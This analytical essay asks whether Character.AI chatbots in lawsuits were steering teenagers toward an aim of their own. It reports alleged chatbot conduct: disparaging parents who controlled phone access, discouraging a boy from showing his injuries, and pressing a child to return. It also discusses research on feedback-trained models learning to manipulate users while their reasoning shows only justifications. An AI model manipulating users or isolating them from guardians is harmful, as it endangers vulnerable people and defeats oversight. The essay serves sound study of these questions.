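| Sign | J.F. | Juliana | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the topic of parents unprompted | Unknowable | Not met by Hero | Unknowable |
| Persists across unrelated characters | Met | Unknowable | Unknowable |
| Changes tactics when the user resists | Unknowable | Unknowable | Unknowable |
| Targets whoever threatens access | Met | Not met by Hero | Unknowable |
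| Hides the aim from parents or moderators | Not met | Not met by Hero | Unknowable |
| Forgoes a fitting reply for a later result | Unknowable | Unknowable | Unknowable |

Nina's column has no answers because her own messages about her mother are missing, and the published lines do not show whether more than one character attacked her mother. Her mother controlled the app, so the lines would fit a character that attacks whoever threatens access, but they would fit sycophancy or role-play equally well.

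J.F.'s case showed two of the signs, though neither clearly. Unrelated characters disparaged his parents, who could take away his phone. But characters also sided against his mother over a forgotten pencil sharpener and a song, and one argued that Christians were hypocrites, even though none of these disputes threatened his access.

The lawyers allege that Shonie raised self-harm with J.F. unprompted, which is serious but isn't about his parents. In exchanges about his parents where both sides are public, J.F. had usually complained first.

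One possible change of tactics involves the character modeled on Billie Eilish, which called J.F. "amazing" and also taunted him as a "spoiled kid" for doing nothing about his parents. If the taunts began after praise had failed to move him, that would look like adaptation, but the complaint doesn't give the order. In another chat, a character ignored his objection and carried on, which shows disregard for his wishes but no change of approach.

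The evidence on concealment counts against the idea that the chatbots had a goal of their own. When J.F. mentioned that his parents didn't know about a chat, the character insulted them but did not ask him to keep it secret. The character that discouraged him from showing his injuries helped keep his parents from learning about the injuries, but not about any aim of its own.

The assessments of Hero rest on reporters' descriptions of its chats and don't cover Juliana's other characters. A chatbot trying to protect its access to her would have had little reason to support therapy, since a therapist might learn about the chats and tell her parents. It could in theory have given good advice to win more trust later, but if both sabotage and support count as steering, no transcript could count against the idea that the chatbot was steering her. The last sign is therefore unknowable for all three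 teenagers. Researchers would need the old model to compare what it wrote with the other replies it was likely to give.

### The case for steering, and the reply

J.F.'s chats provide the strongest case that the chatbots had a goal of their own, because the characters acted much as a person might if he wanted a boy to himself. Several characters with little in common disparaged his parents, who were the people most likely to end the chats. Many of the family's disputes were about his phone. Other characters praised him and said they adored him, and one discouraged him from asking his parents for help. The *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* describes the app building his trust, alienating him from others and then promoting harmful acts.

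The model wouldn't have needed an unusual goal to behave this way. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off first. The robot must stay on to fetch the coffee, so by their definition it also intends to stay on. Similarly, almost any goal that required more conversation would give a chatbot a reason to weaken anyone who could end it.

The counterargument is that J.F. created much of the pattern himself by bringing the same grievance to one character after another, all generated by the same model. He and his parents were also arguing about his phone, so any character that took his side would have ended up opposing the people who controlled his access.

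The lawyers also had reason to pick out the hostile replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that J.F. received 3,000 replies. If 1% were hostile to his parents, there were 30 hostile replies, and if 5% were, there were 150. Either total is more than the number of hostile lines in the complaint. The exchanges are also undated, so the progression from trust to harm may come from the order in which the lawyers arranged the quotes.

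The hostility backfired by leading A.F. to the app, but this is weaker evidence against the steering theory than it seems. Arghal and colleagues warn that when a system fails to reach a supposed goal, it may lack the ability rather than the goal. A 2023 model could have been trying to prolong chats and been bad at it.

### How much the evidence should move belief

Bayes' rule shows how much weight such evidence deserves. Let S mean that the model was steering J.F. toward a goal of its own, and let N mean that it was not, so that some mix of the other three explanations is true. After seeing evidence E, the odds are

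P(S | E) / P(N | E) = [P(S) / P(N)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | N)]

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. If both predicted it equally well, the ratio is 1 and belief should not change, however shocking the evidence is.

The probabilities in the table below are all invented to illustrate the method. The table starts with a 5% probability that the chatbots were steering users toward a goal of their own, then adds one piece of evidence at a time.

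| Evidence | Chance if steering | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in steering afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The excerpts show several characters disparaging his parents | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| Many of the disputes are about his phone | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 7.4% |
| Hero advises Juliana to see a therapist | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 3.1% |

The two most suspicious-looking facts raise the probability that the chatbots were steering users toward a goal of their own by less than three percentage points, because an agreeable chatbot talking to a boy who was angry about his phone would very likely have produced them too. Hero's advice lowers the probability by more than those facts raise it, assuming Juliana and J.F. were using similar models. Someone who started at 20% would end at 13%.

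The first row treats all the characters as one piece of evidence because they shared a model, a user and a complaint, and so were not independent. If five hostile characters each had a ratio of 2, counting them separately would give a combined ratio of 32 and wrongly raise belief from 5% to 63%.

A well-designed test could change belief in steering far more than another hundred screenshots if its result were unlikely under the rival explanations. Suppose an experiment showed that the old model attacked whoever controlled the phone, even when the user was angry with someone else. If this result had a 60% chance under steering and a 3% chance otherwise, the ratio would be 20, and belief in steering would rise from 3.1% to 39%. The reader who had reached 13% would be at 75%.

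### When tuning for engagement creates an aim

Engagement tuning and steering are separate explanations, but the first could lead to the second. If the company's engineers rewarded longer chats, the model could learn to pursue them as a goal.

Whether a chatbot could acquire an aim from the rewards depends on how the company used them. The Chai system that Irvine and colleagues tested used them only to select among replies, so the chatbot itself could not have acquired an aim this way. The chatbot and the scorer together might still pass the test devised by Ward and colleagues, because if the scorer predicted that a user was certain to continue whatever the reply, it would have no basis for choosing among the candidates, and the selection would change. The combined system behaves as if it intends longer chats, even though the part that writes the replies does not. Ward and colleagues acknowledge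 that their test can attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems.

Fine-tuning changes the chatbot, but it can produce either a habit or an aim. Ward and colleagues discuss an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a coin normally lies at the far right of each level. An agent trained on it learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when researchers put it somewhere else. Agents trained with the coin in many different places learned to collect it.

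A chatbot tuned for long chats could go wrong in the same way. If siding with teenagers against their parents was usually followed by more messages, the chatbot might learn simply to side with them, or it might learn to predict what will keep each user writing and write that. J.F. would have seen much the same replies either way. The replies would differ if a boy wrote that he wanted to give up his phone for a month to please his mother. A chatbot that habitually took his side would support him, while one that aimed to prolong contact would try to talk him out of it.

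Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence that training on feedback can give a chatbot something close to an aim. In one of their settings, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The trained chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. This goes beyond flattery because the reward depended on changing what the user did next.

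The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only two turns. It is also unclear how much the chatbot was planning. When the researchers let trained models write private reasoning before answering, some of it was consistent with strategic manipulation. More often, the reasoning justified the rewarded answer as the right one, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". A chatbot could therefore learn to steer users without writing down a plan, and an engineer who read its reasoning might find only justifications for its answers.

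A chatbot could also come to pursue a longer-term goal than any single round of training rewards. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their recommendation systems. Even if each round rewards only short-term results, keeping the versions that earn the most may favor manipulation that raises earnings over a long period. A chatbot company would be selecting in a similar way if it kept whichever version had the highest monthly user retention.

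Another lawsuit contains an allegation that could fit a learned goal. According to NewsNation's *Mother sues Character.AI over 'sexting' messages with 11-year-old*, the complaint says that when the child took a break, the chatbots mounted an "aggressive effort to regain his attention". As with the messages that Juliana allegedly received, the timing of these messages would reflect how the company built the app, so only their wording could reveal anything about the model.

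### Experiments that could decide

The most direct test would be to replay J.F.'s full conversations to the 2023 model with his parents' role changed. His published chats all resemble the first row of this table, the only row where a chatbot that agrees with the user and one that steers the user toward its own goal would give the same reply.

| Situation in the chat | A character that agrees with the user attacks | A character that protects access attacks |
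|---|---|---|
| He is angry with his mother, who controls the phone | His mother | His mother |
| He is angry with his mother, but his father controls the phone | His mother | His father |
| He is angry with his father, but his mother controls the phone | His father | His mother |
| He is angry with his mother, who has promised never to take the phone | His mother | Nobody, or much less often |

Researchers would need to collect many replies for each row and have them scored by people who didn't know the hypothesis. They could add a version in which the user defends his parents, to see whether the character gives up or tries another approach.

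Small changes in wording can mislead such a test. In one example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence likely triggered the refusal by drawing attention to the explosive. The test, however, would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped once the user already had the knowledge. Similarly, a promise about the phone could make a mother seem kinder, so that an agreeable character would go easier on her. Researchers would need to test several wordings of the promise and include a control in which the mother makes an equally kind promise about something else.

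Researchers could test whether tuning created the aim by running the same scenes on versions of the model saved before and after tuning. If only the later version directed its attacks at whoever controlled the phone, tuning would be the likely source. If both versions did, the model probably learned the pattern from its original training text, which includes many jealous lovers. An increase in the total number of attacks would show that tuning made the model more hostile, but not that it gave the model an aim.

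Researchers could also look inside the model. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that outsiders can examine, move through small mazes toward a marked square. They trained *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to recover the model's representation of its own position, the goal's position and its planned moves. The probes recovered a coarse map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it.

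A similar probe might detect whether a chatbot represents the user as about to leave. Finding such a representation would not show that the chatbot had a goal of its own, since any model that predicts dialogue has to keep track of goodbyes. Researchers would then have to alter that signal and check whether the attacks on parents became more or less frequent. Even a negative result would leave some doubt because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a system's planning may not be recognizable as planning to influence someone.

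In some mazes, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward it. This is more likely because it had learned that keys usually matter in mazes than because it had a goal of collecting them. There is reason for similar caution in reading J.F.'s chats, since a chatbot that keeps returning to a boy's conflict with his parents may likewise have learned that conflict usually matters in stories.

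All of this depends on someone having kept the old model and the logs. The sale of Character.AI excludes minors' data, so the two could end up with different owners.

### Why a verdict on the 2023 model would not settle the question for 2026

A finding that the 2023 model behind J.F.'s chatbots had a goal, or had none, would not show that the same is true of a differently trained model. Character.AI reportedly changed the models behind its characters in 2024. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system trained over longer periods has more opportunity to learn manipulation, because some results, such as making a person dependent, take many steps. A companion app that remembered months of chats and trained on how they turned out would therefore be a much better candidate for steering users than one that started each chat afresh.

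In tests, the behavior of newer models also depended heavily on their instructions. *CogManip* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 in 4,000 additional dialogues with prompts that put the models under special pressure. Changing the system-level objective substantially changed which manipulative strategies DeepSeek-V3.2 used. Instructions that stressed compliance tended to reduce the more serious kinds, while instructions that stressed a goal could lead to more covert emotional control. The researchers set these goals, so the results do not show that either model had aims of its own. However, a model could pass a laboratory test and still behave differently in a companion app with hidden instructions to keep users talking.

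People may also be easy to influence once a model has such an objective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The researchers measured short-term changes, and nobody has shown a comparable effect on how teenagers see their parents. Anyone auditing a current companion app would need to test the whole product, including its instructions, memory and any software that selects replies.
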